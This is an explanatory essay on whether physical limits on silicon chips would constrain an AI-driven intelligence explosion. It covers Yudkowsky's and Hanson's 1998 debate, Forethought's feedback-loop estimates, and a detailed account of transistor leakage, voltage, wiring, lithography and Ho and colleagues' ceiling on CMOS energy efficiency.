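In an essay of 1996, Yudkowsky gave a simple illustration of what such a workforce might do. Computer speed doubles about every two years because human researchers keep finding improvements. Suppose that computers reach human level and take over the research. They spend two years doubling computer speed. They then run on the faster machines and think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of thinking takes them only one year, and the doubling after that takes six months:

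2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of them. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

No real computer can be infinitely fast, but a limit on hardware would hardly change the timetable. After n doublings, only 4/2ⁿ years of the series remain. Ho and colleagues' ceiling leaves CMOS room for seven full doublings of energy efficiency. If speed could rise only as far as efficiency did, computers would become 128 times faster and then stop getting faster 11 days before the four years were up. The limit would remove the growth due in those last 11 days, which is almost all of the growth in the series.

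The economist Robin Hanson attacked the argument in September 1998, in a debate on the Extropians mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He could not tell whether the doubling time was supposed to depend on all the thinking in the world or only on thinking about computer hardware, and he thought history counted against both. The human population had tripled since 1930, and the number of people working on hardware had grown over the previous half-century, but doubling times had not shortened in proportion. Hanson wrote that nobody would expect the doubling time to halve if the industry doubled its research staff the next year.

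The series leaves out the possibility that improvements get harder to find. Suppose each doubling takes g times as much research as the one before. The researchers have also become twice as fast, so each doubling takes g/2 times as long as the last, and the total for any g below 2 is:

4 / (2 − g) years

If g is 1, the total is Yudkowsky's four years, and if g is 1.5, it is eight. If g is 2, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. If g is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. Hanson's evidence suggests that g is greater than 1, since a growing workforce had not brought proportionately faster progress, but it doesn't show that g is as high as 2. He also had no figures for the workforce and asked other members to supply them.

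Hanson was also counting researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's argument was about how fast they think. Doubling one engineer's speed avoids the duplicated work that can come with adding a second engineer. But the series assumes that everything speeds up together, and a chip factory takes just as long to build however fast its designers think.

Yudkowsky replied on the same day that he had meant the series as an illustration, "not a technical argument". He agreed that nothing justified extending the doublings forever. His real claim was that technology that improves intelligence creates positive feedback, and he expected sudden jumps from nanotechnology, quantum computers and AI systems that rewrite their own code. Damien Sullivan answered that the feedback already existed. Engineers used existing chips to lay out and simulate new ones, and he doubted they could have designed the latest processors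 without them. He expected the next step to continue exponential growth and saw no reason for it to become explosive. This is a good reason not to treat the historical trend as the work of unaided humans, but in 1998 people still had to supply the ideas, and the speed at which they thought was fixed.

Hanson had made a related point to Finney eleven days earlier. Finney expected the total power of computers to overtake that of human brains within a few decades, and problem-solving ability to grow with it. Hanson replied that even if Finney was right, the economy would double only about every two years, which might be too slow for the kind of singularity under discussion. Whether two-year doublings count as a takeoff depends partly on the definition, but they would be far faster than any economic growth so far.

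Yudkowsky's reply also treated the hardware for human-level AI separately from the hardware for what follows. He believed that, with a Manhattan Project behind him, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years on a computer equal to the brain, or within about ten on a substantial fraction of the Internet of 1998. He therefore thought existing machines were enough. He expected explosive growth to follow within a year, and for the hardware behind it he relied on Drexler's assurance that very fast technology was physically possible. His confidence about software now looks misplaced. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose ideas had started the debate, was more cautious. He thought the second most likely future was one in which people never learn to manage the complexity of software and no singularity happens.

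### Three feedback loops

Recent models separate the kinds of progress that Yudkowsky's series combined. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough note, identifies three feedback loops. AI systems could write better AI software, design better chips, or, together with robots, build more chips. Each increases "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how well the software uses it. The three gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.

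For software, Forethought started from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs during a lifetime of learning. It assumed that OpenAI would train a future GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP and that each operation would be about as useful as one in a brain, which would make training 10⁵ times less efficient than human learning. OpenAI has since released a model called GPT-6 Astra, but the 10²⁹ FLOP was an extrapolation, not a reported figure for that model. Forethought added another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not find the best possible algorithms. The midpoint of the total is about 12 orders of magnitude.

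For chips, it assumed that the current technology could still improve by Ho and colleagues' factor of about 200, or roughly 2 orders of magnitude. It then estimated how efficient any computer that erases bits could be. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, and an 8-bit operation needs about ten erasures, since it turns two 8-bit numbers into one and discards some intermediate results. This gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, over 6 orders of magnitude better than 2025 chips.

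Forethought used the energy available to run chips to estimate how much chip production could grow. AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, a share that could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000 times. Together these increases come to about 5 orders of magnitude, and capturing all of the Sun's output would add another 9.

The table compares the totals for Earth with what remains if chips never improve beyond conventional CMOS.

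| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude, near the Landauer limit | Orders of magnitude, conventional CMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 2 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 23 | 19 |

On these figures, a takeoff confined to conventional chips would lose 4 of the 23 orders of magnitude. Even if software could improve by only 5 orders of magnitude, enough to match the brain, a takeoff on conventional chips would still have 12. But these are physical limits, and a takeoff could reach practical limits much sooner. Raising the energy supply 3,000-fold would take about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A takeoff that could not expand its power supply would depend much more on software and better chips.

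The loops also run at different speeds. Developers can run a better algorithm on existing chips as soon as they have it, whereas a new chip design takes months to manufacture and a new factory takes years to build. Forethought therefore distinguishes a "software intelligence explosion", in which better software alone is enough to accelerate progress, from explosions that also need better chips or more of them. If the software kind is possible, a takeoff could begin and advance far on silicon already installed.

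### Do AI researchers need more chips for their experiments?

How much computing a takeoff requires depends on how much AI research relies on experiments. Researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. Automation could add a million researchers without adding any chips, and each would then have a tiny share of the computing for experiments.

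Suppose half of a research project's time goes into thinking and writing code, and the other half into waiting for experiments to finish. AI systems that did the first half instantly would only double the project's speed. To go any faster, they would need more chips, or ways to learn as much from fewer and smaller experiments.

Those who expect rapid software progress think that AI researchers might get more from the same computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, catching mistakes before a run starts, stopping failing runs early, or testing ideas on small models and predicting the results on large ones. Sceptics answer that some improvements appear only at large scale, so small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls very fast improvement after the full automation of AI research "quite plausible", and judges that the bottlenecks "don't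 clearly seem strong enough" to prevent it. It is more doubtful that large numbers of expert AI systems could then develop radical new technologies within a couple of years.

The historical record cannot settle the dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten's review, algorithms improved about threefold a year while the computing used for training grew about 3.6-fold. Because both grew together, the better algorithms may have come from cleverer researchers, larger experiments, or both. A direct test would hold the chips constant while sharply increasing research effort. If software progress then slowed, a long takeoff would need a growing supply of computing, and silicon's limits would matter much sooner.

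### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar computer

Kurzweil set the most demanding target. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and he dated the singularity to 2045. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so a $1,000 computer would equal about ten billion brains, more than the human population.

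If each calculation took as much energy as an FP4 operation at Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling, this computer would draw about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. At the efficiency that Forethought derived from the Landauer limit, it would still draw about 3 megawatts. At that power and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost more than the computer within about three hours. Even a computer built from molecules would need reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, to use less power than that.

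A takeoff does not require computing as cheap as Kurzweil forecasts, which is 10²⁶ operations per second for $1,000. On Carlsmith's central estimate, that speed would be enough for a hundred billion human brains, and AI systems could take over AI research long before computing became that cheap. Silicon could therefore fall short of Kurzweil's forecast by many orders of magnitude and still support a takeoff.

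## What stops silicon transistors from improving?

Silicon transistors run into several limits as they shrink. Some are physical and would apply to any device of the same size. Others come from the way a MOSFET switches, so a different kind of switch might avoid them. A few are economic, because engineers know how to make a better chip but not yet at a price customers would pay.

### Insulators that leak

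A MOSFET's gate and channel form a capacitor, which is a pair of conductors with an insulator between them. The larger the capacitance, the more charge a given gate voltage draws into the channel. For an insulator of area A and thickness d, the capacitance is:

C = Kε₀A/d

Here ε₀ is a constant of nature, and K is the material's dielectric constant, about 4 for silicon oxide. When engineers shorten a channel, they have to thin the insulator too, or the gate controls the channel less well. Fowler reported in 1997 that the oxide had thinned from 10 to 5 nanometres in five years, and he expected trouble at 2 nanometres, where electrons tunnel through it.

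Electrons can tunnel through an insulator because they behave partly as waves. The wave dies away exponentially inside the insulator, but if the layer is thin enough, the electron has some chance of turning up on the other side. In silicon oxide, each 0.2-nanometre reduction in thickness increases this leakage roughly tenfold, so thinning a layer from 3 nanometres to 1 would multiply it by about ten billion.

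Engineers turned to a different insulator. One with a K of 20 can be five times as thick as silicon oxide and give the gate the same capacitance. In the 1990s the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* described such "high-k" insulators as yet to be demonstrated. Intel put one based on hafnium into its processors in 2007. These materials have a lower energy barrier to electrons, which cancels part of the gain, but they allowed gates to keep shrinking after silicon oxide had become too thin. Tunnelling is still a physical limit for any device, because any insulator a few atoms thick will leak.

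### Channels that don't switch off

When a MOSFET is off, an energy barrier in the channel keeps the source's electrons from reaching the drain. The gate is supposed to set the height of this barrier, but the voltage on the drain also affects it. The drain of a long channel is too far away to have much effect, but in a short channel its field lowers the barrier, and current leaks through a transistor that should be off. Fowler noted that laboratories had already made transistors of about 30 nanometres, but that these had faults such as failing to turn off.

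At even shorter channel lengths, electrons tunnel straight from source to drain. In *Switching Energy in CMOS Logic*, Mukhopadhyay, Raychowdhury and Roy model only the electrons that jump over the barrier, for channels longer than 10 nanometres. Source-to-drain tunnelling is a physical limit, whereas the drain's interference comes from the MOSFET's design, and engineers can reduce it by changing the transistor's shape.

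Engineers can make the channel thinner, so that no part of it is far from the gate, and put the gate on more sides. The National Academies estimated that an ordinary flat MOSFET would work down to a channel length of about 100 nanometres, or 50 with a better arrangement of impurities. Gates on both sides of the channel would lower the limit to 25, but nobody yet knew how to manufacture such a transistor.

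Chipmakers eventually adopted the FinFET. Its channel is a thin upright fin of silicon, and the gate covers the fin on three sides. Intel's 22-nanometre chips of 2011 used it, and TSMC began trial production of its own version in 2013.

Ho and colleagues illustrate how much FinFETs reduce leakage with Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors and a power limit of 700 watts. If each transistor leaked 10 billionths of an ampere, as some older MOSFETs did, leakage alone would use 520 watts. If each leaked as little as one FinFET they cite, the total would be about a hundredth of a watt. This comparison overstates the FinFET's advantage, because designers of fast chips accept leakier transistors in exchange for speed. Still, leakage did not overtake switching power by the end of the 2000s, as industry forecasts from early that decade had predicted. It had risen from about 0.01 percent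 of switching power in 1-micrometre chips to about 10 percent in 100-nanometre chips, but one measurement from 2014 put it below 2 percent of a processor's energy.

TSMC's 2-nanometre process replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets and wraps the gate completely around each one. This gate-all-around, or nanosheet, transistor controls the channel more tightly and leaks less than a FinFET, according to Jacobs in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*. The gate now covers every side of the channel, so no further step of this kind is possible.

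### The 60-millivolt rule

Even a perfectly shaped MOSFET cannot switch on abruptly. The electrons in the source have a range of thermal energies, and the number with enough energy to clear a barrier of height E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. An electron carries a charge q, so raising the gate voltage by V lowers the barrier by at most qV. The current therefore grows by a factor of:

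r = exp(qV/kT)

Solving for the voltage gives:

V = (kT/q) ln r

At room temperature, kT/q is about 26 millivolts. For a tenfold change in current, ln r is 2.3, so V is about 60 millivolts. At 100 degrees Celsius, which a busy chip can reach, V is about 74 millivolts. Real transistors need somewhat more because part of the gate voltage never reaches the barrier. For the current at the threshold to be 100,000 times the current in the off state, the gate voltage must change by at least 300 millivolts to reach the threshold.

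The formula doesn't depend on any property of silicon or on the transistor's size, so it also applies to smaller MOSFETs and to those with a nanotube channel. But the derivation assumes that the switch works by raising and lowering a barrier against thermally excited electrons, so the limit applies only to MOSFETs and closely related devices.

*Device Proposals beyond Silicon CMOS* (Solomon, 2010) reviewed ways around the limit on how sharply a MOSFET can switch off. In a tunnel transistor, electrons enter the channel by tunnelling from a band of energies with a sharp upper edge. That edge excludes the few very energetic electrons that would leak over a MOSFET's barrier, so the current can fall more sharply than in a MOSFET. At the time, only a carbon nanotube device had clearly done this, and its current was too small for fast circuits. Another proposal adds a ferroelectric material, whose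 internal charges line up together, to the gate to amplify the gate voltage. None of these devices has replaced the ordinary MOSFET in mainstream processors.

Cooling a chip helps too, because kT/q is proportional to temperature. In liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, the 60 millivolts fall to 15. But even an ideal refrigerator would use 2.9 joules to remove each joule of heat from a chip that cold, and real refrigerators use several times as much.

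### Why the voltage stopped falling

The 60-millivolt rule leads to a minimum supply voltage. In a chain of inverters, the two-transistor circuits that swap 1s and 0s, a small change in each inverter's input must produce a larger change in its output. Otherwise, a voltage slightly above the midpoint between 0 and 1 produces a smaller difference from the midpoint at every stage, until the signal disappears. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that this amplification requires an on-current at least four times the off-current. A tenfold change in current takes at least 60 millivolts, so a fourfold change takes at least log₁₀(4) × 60 ≈ 36 millivolts, which is the lowest possible supply voltage.

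Processors today run at about 0.7 volts. At 36 millivolts, about a twentieth of that, a transistor that is on carries hardly more current than one that is off, so every operation takes very long, and idle transistors leak in the meantime. Ho and colleagues cite a calculation that a circuit multiplying two 16-bit numbers uses the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that, the extra leakage outweighs the energy saved by lowering the voltage. Another estimate puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage down and 0.3 to drive enough current.

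When chips ran on about 3 volts, the National Academies asked why engineers did not immediately cut the supply to 0.1 volts, which would reduce switching energy about a thousandfold. To keep a circuit fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers must also lower the threshold voltage, but then the transistor is no longer fully off at zero volts. Halving the threshold of an ideal transistor from 0.4 to 0.2 volts would increase its leakage about 2,000 times.

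Dennard scaling requires voltages to fall in proportion to transistor size, and it ended because leakage stopped them from doing so. Suppose engineers halve all the dimensions of a chip that gives off 50 watts per square centimetre, the cooling capacity that the National Academies assumed for a package.

| | Voltage halves, clock doubles | Voltage fixed, clock doubles | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
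|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits per unit area | × 4 | × 4 | × 4 |
| Capacitance of each circuit | × ½ | × ½ | × ½ |
| Clock rate | × 2 | × 2 | × 1 |
| Voltage squared | × ¼ | × 1 | × 1 |
| Heat, watts per square centimetre | 50 | 200 | 100 |

If the voltage stays fixed and the package can still remove only 50 watts, half the circuits must stay idle at any moment, even at the old clock rate. After another halving, three quarters must stay idle. Designers call the idle part dark silicon. They fill some of it with memory, which switches rarely, and some with circuits built for particular tasks, which do more useful work per joule.

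Better cooling has slightly raised the limit on how much heat a chip can give off per unit of area. An H100 chip with an area of 8.14 square centimetres, running at 700 watts, gives off at most 86 watts per square centimetre, because some of that power goes to the memory chips beside it. Physics limits how fast heat can leave the silicon, but in practice the limit is largely economic, since operators can pay for liquid cooling or spread the work over more chips.

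### Wires use more energy than switches

A circuit sends signals by charging and discharging the capacitance of its wires and of the transistor gates they connect to. To charge a capacitance C to a voltage V, the power supply moves a charge CV through V volts, so it delivers CV² of energy. Half of this energy is stored in the capacitance, and the transistor's resistance turns the other half into heat. When another transistor connects the wire to ground, the stored half becomes heat too. Each complete cycle therefore turns CV² of energy into heat, whatever the resistance.

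A wire's capacitance per unit length depends on its proportions. If its width, height and the gaps to its neighbours all halve, the facing surfaces have half the area per unit length but are half as far apart, so the capacitance stays the same. Ho and colleagues found that it stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre in the industry's roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. A transistor's capacitance, by contrast, falls as the transistor shrinks.

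Charging and discharging a 1-millimetre wire takes about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) at 0.7 volts and a capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre. Ho and colleagues put the arithmetic of one 16-bit floating-point (FP16) operation at about 150 femtojoules. Sending one bit across a small part of a chip therefore takes about two thirds as much energy as the arithmetic of a 16-bit operation. Each micrometre of wire takes about 900 electrons to charge, so a switch that could work with a single electron would save little energy if it had to drive ordinary wires.

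Solomon estimated that the smallest transistors of the 22-nanometre generation needed about 10⁻¹⁸ joules to switch, or 10⁻¹⁶ including the wires. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found a smaller increase for an earlier generation. Their inverter needed 33,000 kT by itself, 220,000 kT when driving four others, and 1.2 million kT on average with realistic wiring. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that attributed about half of a whole processor's switching power to wires, and they think the share has probably grown since.

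Signals that leave the chip use far more energy than signals that stay on it. Reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number uses as much energy as more than 500 FP16 operations. An AI chip has to use each number many times after fetching it, or most of its energy will go to moving data.

Long wires are slow as well. A signal's travel time is proportional to rcL², where r and c are the wire's resistance and capacitance per unit length and L is its length. Halving a wire's width and height quadruples r and leaves c unchanged, so a signal takes four times as long to cover the same distance. According to the National Academies, a transistor in 1-micrometre technology took ten times as long to switch as a signal took to travel a millimetre, but in 0.1-micrometre technology the signal took at least ten times as long as the transistor.

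Manufacturers replaced aluminium wires with copper, which has less resistance, and looked for insulators with a lower dielectric constant (K) to put between them. Better insulators can't help by more than a factor of about four, because silicon oxide has a K of 4 and empty space has a K of 1. Many of the best candidates are also too brittle to survive manufacture. Shorter wires helped more. The National Academies recommended systolic arrays, grids of small processing units that mostly pass data to their neighbours, and Google later built its TPU chips for AI around one. Wire capacitance physically limits any device that signals by charging wires, but engineers have a lot of freedom in how much wire they use.

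### Power from the back of the wafer

A chip also needs wires to bring in power. An H100 drawing 700 watts entirely at 0.7 volts would need a current of about 1,000 amperes. At that current, a resistance of only 50 millionths of an ohm in the wires would lower the voltage reaching the transistors by 0.05 volts, so designers have to supply extra voltage to compensate. Until recently, the power wires ran through the same stack of metal layers as the signal wires and competed with them for space.

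Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other face of the wafer, underneath the transistors. This allows thicker power wires and leaves more room for signal wires on the front. *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！* (大原, 2026) describes the gains TSMC reported for A16, its first process with backside power. Chips run 8 to 10 percent faster at the same power, or use 15 to 20 percent less power at the same speed, and fit 7 to 10 percent more transistors. 大原 suggests that power delivery may account for more of these gains than any change to the transistors. 大原 also notes that Intel went from 15 metal layers to 18 when it added backside power to an earlier process. TSMC's drawing shows 19 both before and after, though the drawing may be only schematic.

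### No two transistors are alike

Dennard's rule treats all the transistors on a chip as identical, but manufacturers cannot choose where each impurity atom lands. A channel region 50 nanometres long, 50 wide and 20 deep, with 10¹⁸ impurity atoms per cubic centimetre, contains 50 of them on average. Random counts vary by about the square root of the average, so a typical transistor has about 7 too many or too few, an error of 14 percent. If engineers halve the dimensions and double the concentration, as Dennard's rule requires, the average falls to about 12 atoms and the typical error doubles to 28 percent.

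These errors change the threshold voltage. Transistors with low thresholds leak and those with high thresholds are slow, so designers raise the supply voltage until even the slow ones are fast enough. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that their ideal transistor would reach the target speed with a supply of about 10 kT/q, or 0.26 volts. Imperfect gate control and a 10 percent variation in barrier height together raise this to about 42 kT/q, or 1.1 volts. By these figures, most of the supply voltage compensates for the difference between real transistors and ideal ones.

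FinFETs and nanosheets also helped here. Their shape gives the gate enough control of the channel that the channel needs hardly any impurities, which removes a large source of error. Small differences in the thickness of each fin or sheet remain. Designers can't change the fact that matter is made of atoms, but how much this affects a circuit depends on its design.

On-chip memory is especially sensitive to mismatched transistors. The usual memory cell has six transistors. Four form two inverters, each feeding its output to the other's input, so the pair holds a 1 or a 0. The other two connect the cell to the wires that read and write it. If the inverters are badly matched, reading the bit can flip it. A large chip has many millions of these cells, built from some of its smallest transistors, and nearly all the cells must work. Designers therefore can't shrink memory cells as freely as logic.

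TSMC's figures for its 2-nanometre process are indirect evidence that memory is shrinking more slowly than logic. Jacobs reports that logic circuits became up to 20 percent denser, but designs that mix logic, memory and analogue circuits became only about 15 percent denser. If logic took up half the area of such a design, the rest became only about 10 percent denser. When memory shrinks more slowly than logic, a chip of a given size holds fewer numbers for each arithmetic unit and has to fetch more of them from outside, which uses 5 picojoules a bit.

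### The price of printing

Chipmakers print their patterns with light. If the light has wavelength λ, the smallest line that a single exposure can print in a regular pattern of lines and gaps is about:

λ / (4 × NA)

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best machines using 193-nanometre ultraviolet light have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35 and limits line width to no less than 36 nanometres. TSMC used this immersion method for its 40-nanometre process in 2008. Manufacturers later printed finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure took time and money. They then turned to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. EUV machines with an NA of 0.33 can print lines of about 10 nanometres, and a newer version called High-NA, with an NA of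 0.55, can print lines of about 6 nanometres.

TSMC does not plan to use High-NA machines until 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production, 张 reports in *台积电法说会*. The machines already exist, so the limit on TSMC's line widths until then is economic.

In 1997 Fowler put the cost of a chip factory at over $2 billion and the cost of a machine for printing patterns at about $10 million. These investments had paid for themselves because the number of devices on a given area of silicon rose exponentially while the cost of that area stayed about the same, but he warned that this was not guaranteed to continue. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent of it for advanced processes. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei,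 said that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

These costs have not stopped TSMC. Starting 2-nanometre production reduced its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, but the margin was still 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Its customers may no longer be getting cheaper transistors, though. If a new process fits 15 percent more transistors on a wafer but the wafer's price rises by more than 15 percent, each transistor costs more than before, and the customer is paying for lower energy use and higher speed.

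### What factories make in late 2026

The table follows TSMC's own list of its processes, as of November 2026.

| Process | Volume production began | Transistor |
|---|---|---|
| N7 (7-nanometre) | 2018 | FinFET |
| N5 (5-nanometre) | 2020 | FinFET |
| N3 (3-nanometre) | 2022 | FinFET |
| N2 (2-nanometre) | Last quarter of 2025 | Nanosheet |
| A16 | No date given | Nanosheet, with power from the back |

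N2 brought in 8 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3 percent in the second, while the three FinFET processes brought in 71 percent, so most of what the company sells is still at least a generation behind its newest transistor. In August, IBTimes Australia's *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process* relayed a Taiwanese report that A16 would enter mass production in the last quarter of the year. *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that in November mass production was still a target and A16 had earned no revenue, whereas Intel was already shipping chips with backside power from its 18A process. *TSMC, Intel, and Samsung battle over backside power delivery below 2nm* (Fan, 2026) reports that Samsung is also investing heavily in the method.

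The National Academies predicted more than 20 more years of shrinking if engineers remained as inventive as before. The forecast was good: high-k insulators and multiple gates, which no one could manufacture at the time, are now standard. But each generation now improves chips much less than it did under Dennard scaling. N2 fits at most 20 percent more transistors into a given area than an improved version of N3, rather than twice as many, and customers must choose between higher speed and lower power, while earlier generations offered both.

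## How much better can silicon chips get?

Transistors leak, voltages have almost stopped falling, and wires use much of a chip's energy. To estimate how efficient a whole chip could become given these constraints, Ho and colleagues added up the energy that one CMOS operation would still need after engineers had improved every part as far as possible. Their ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule depends on the ranges they assumed for their inputs, and some of those ranges are much better supported than others.

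### The energy of one operation

Ho and colleagues split the energy of an operation into a transistor part and a wire part:

energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and a conventional circuit turns the stored energy into heat whenever it switches. A barrier equal to the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, would be useless in practice because heat alone would carry an electron over it about half the time. With a barrier of 10 kT the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and with 100 kT it is about 1 in 10⁴³. Ho and colleagues took a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, or roughly 7 to 240 kT, from earlier studies.

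The paper gives kT ln 2 at room temperature as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but that is the value of kT, and kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This error of a factor of 1.4 hardly matters, because the paper's range is based on the earlier studies and spans a factor of 33.

The estimate of the number of switches starts with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. Its 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders need 368 transistors in total. This is rounded down to 300, since designers can usually remove a few by optimising the circuit as a whole. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a typical circuit switch at any one time, so the low estimate is 30 switches per operation. The high estimate is 3,000, for a chip that needs ten times as many transistors to control the arithmetic and in which every transistor switches.

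The H100 gives some support for the tenfold overhead. It has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each FP16 operation it completes per cycle at 1.83 gigahertz. Ho and colleagues guessed that at least a third of those transistors, or about 49,000 per operation, serve FP16 arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier should need about 4,800, roughly a tenth as many.

The wire part depends on the length of wire per transistor, which Ho and colleagues estimated from the H100's power at about 240 nanometres. That is five times the 48-nanometre distance between neighbouring gates in the latest chips they considered. The estimate is rough because they attributed all 700 watts to wires and assumed a supply of about 1 volt. At 0.7 volts, the same calculation gives twice the length, but if wires also use only half the power, the length is again about 240 nanometres. For future chips, they kept the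 factor of five and let the distance between gates shrink to between 38 and 2.5 nanometres.

### From ranges to one figure

The table gives their ranges. Each midpoint is halfway between the two ends on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
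| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Length of each wire (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 | 49 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The transistor part alone would allow between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. For the wire part, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but they multiply by the voltage instead of its square. The correct range is 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. Elsewhere they give about 10¹⁹ as the most optimistic figure for wires, so the error probably did not affect their simulation.

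A Monte Carlo simulation combined the ranges by drawing a random value for every quantity, calculating the result, and repeating this many times. Every order of magnitude within a range was equally likely. Because some quantities may rise and fall together in unknown ways, the simulation also correlated the draws by a random amount and in a random direction, which widened the spread of results. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

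Putting the midpoints straight into the formula gives 9.3 × 10¹⁵, about twice the simulation's result. The simulation's result is lower mainly because the two energies add. If a draw has very low wire energy but high transistor energy, the transistors still determine most of the total, so a low value for one part helps little unless the other is also low.

The H100 does not do FP4 arithmetic, so comparing it with the ceiling takes one more step. Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits. An FP16 operation then needs 4² = 16 times as much energy as an FP4 one:

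4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule

The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. Ho and colleagues estimate a 50 percent chance that improvement stops by the time chips are about 207 times as efficient as the H100. The range within one standard deviation of that estimate runs from about 40 times to about 1,000 times.

### What the ceiling does not cover

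The ceiling applies to digital chips that represent information with electric charge, lose most of their switching energy as heat, and keep memory separate from logic. It doesn't cover reversible circuits, analogue circuits, chips that compute inside their memory, or chips that send signals as light. Ho and colleagues also excluded engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotube wires. So the conventional route, which includes nanotube MOSFETs, could in principle pass the ceiling without a new kind of switch.

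Memory outside the chip is a more serious omission. Ho and colleagues based their shortest wires on those inside an arithmetic unit. At the ceiling, an FP4 operation takes 0.21 femtojoules. Fetching one 4-bit number from external memory, at today's 5 picojoules a bit, would use as much energy as 94,000 of these operations.

Reading from memory already takes a large share of a real chip's power. According to NVIDIA, its newest AI chip, Rubin, can read 19.2 terabytes per second from its memory. At 5 picojoules a bit, that takes about 770 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the chip's power rating at 2,300 watts, about three times as much. If arithmetic took no energy but every operation still needed as much data, a program that used the full bandwidth would become only three times as efficient. A 200-fold gain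 requires memory access that uses less energy, or programs that reuse each number far more often.

### Can a chip run on a tenth of a volt?

The lower end of the voltage range is the weakest input. Wire energy depends on the square of the voltage, so reducing the supply from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut it 49-fold. Ho and colleagues rejected the theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts as impractical, but they wanted the range to include the most efficient voltage, which some calculations put near 0.2 volts.

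They also treated leakage as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with such a low voltage. The 60-millivolt rule limits a transistor on a 0.1-volt supply to at most 46 times as much current when on as when off. At the midpoints of the other ranges, a gate and its wire together have a capacitance of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads. Charging them in 100 picoseconds, roughly the time a transistor takes to switch, requires a current of 6 billionths of an ampere. The transistor then leaks at least 0.13 billionths of an ampere when off, so 80 billion of them waste at least about 1 watt.

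One watt of leakage would be trivial in an H100, but it would more than quadruple this hypothetical chip's power use, even if every transistor were perfect. All the switching for as much FP16 arithmetic as an H100 performs would use only about 0.3 watts. Ho and colleagues had estimated the leakage at 24 millionths of a watt or less.

If the real minimum is 0.2 volts, the midpoint calculation gives a maximum improvement of roughly 140-fold instead of 207-fold. With a minimum of 0.5 volts, which some engineers consider realistic, it gives about 70-fold.

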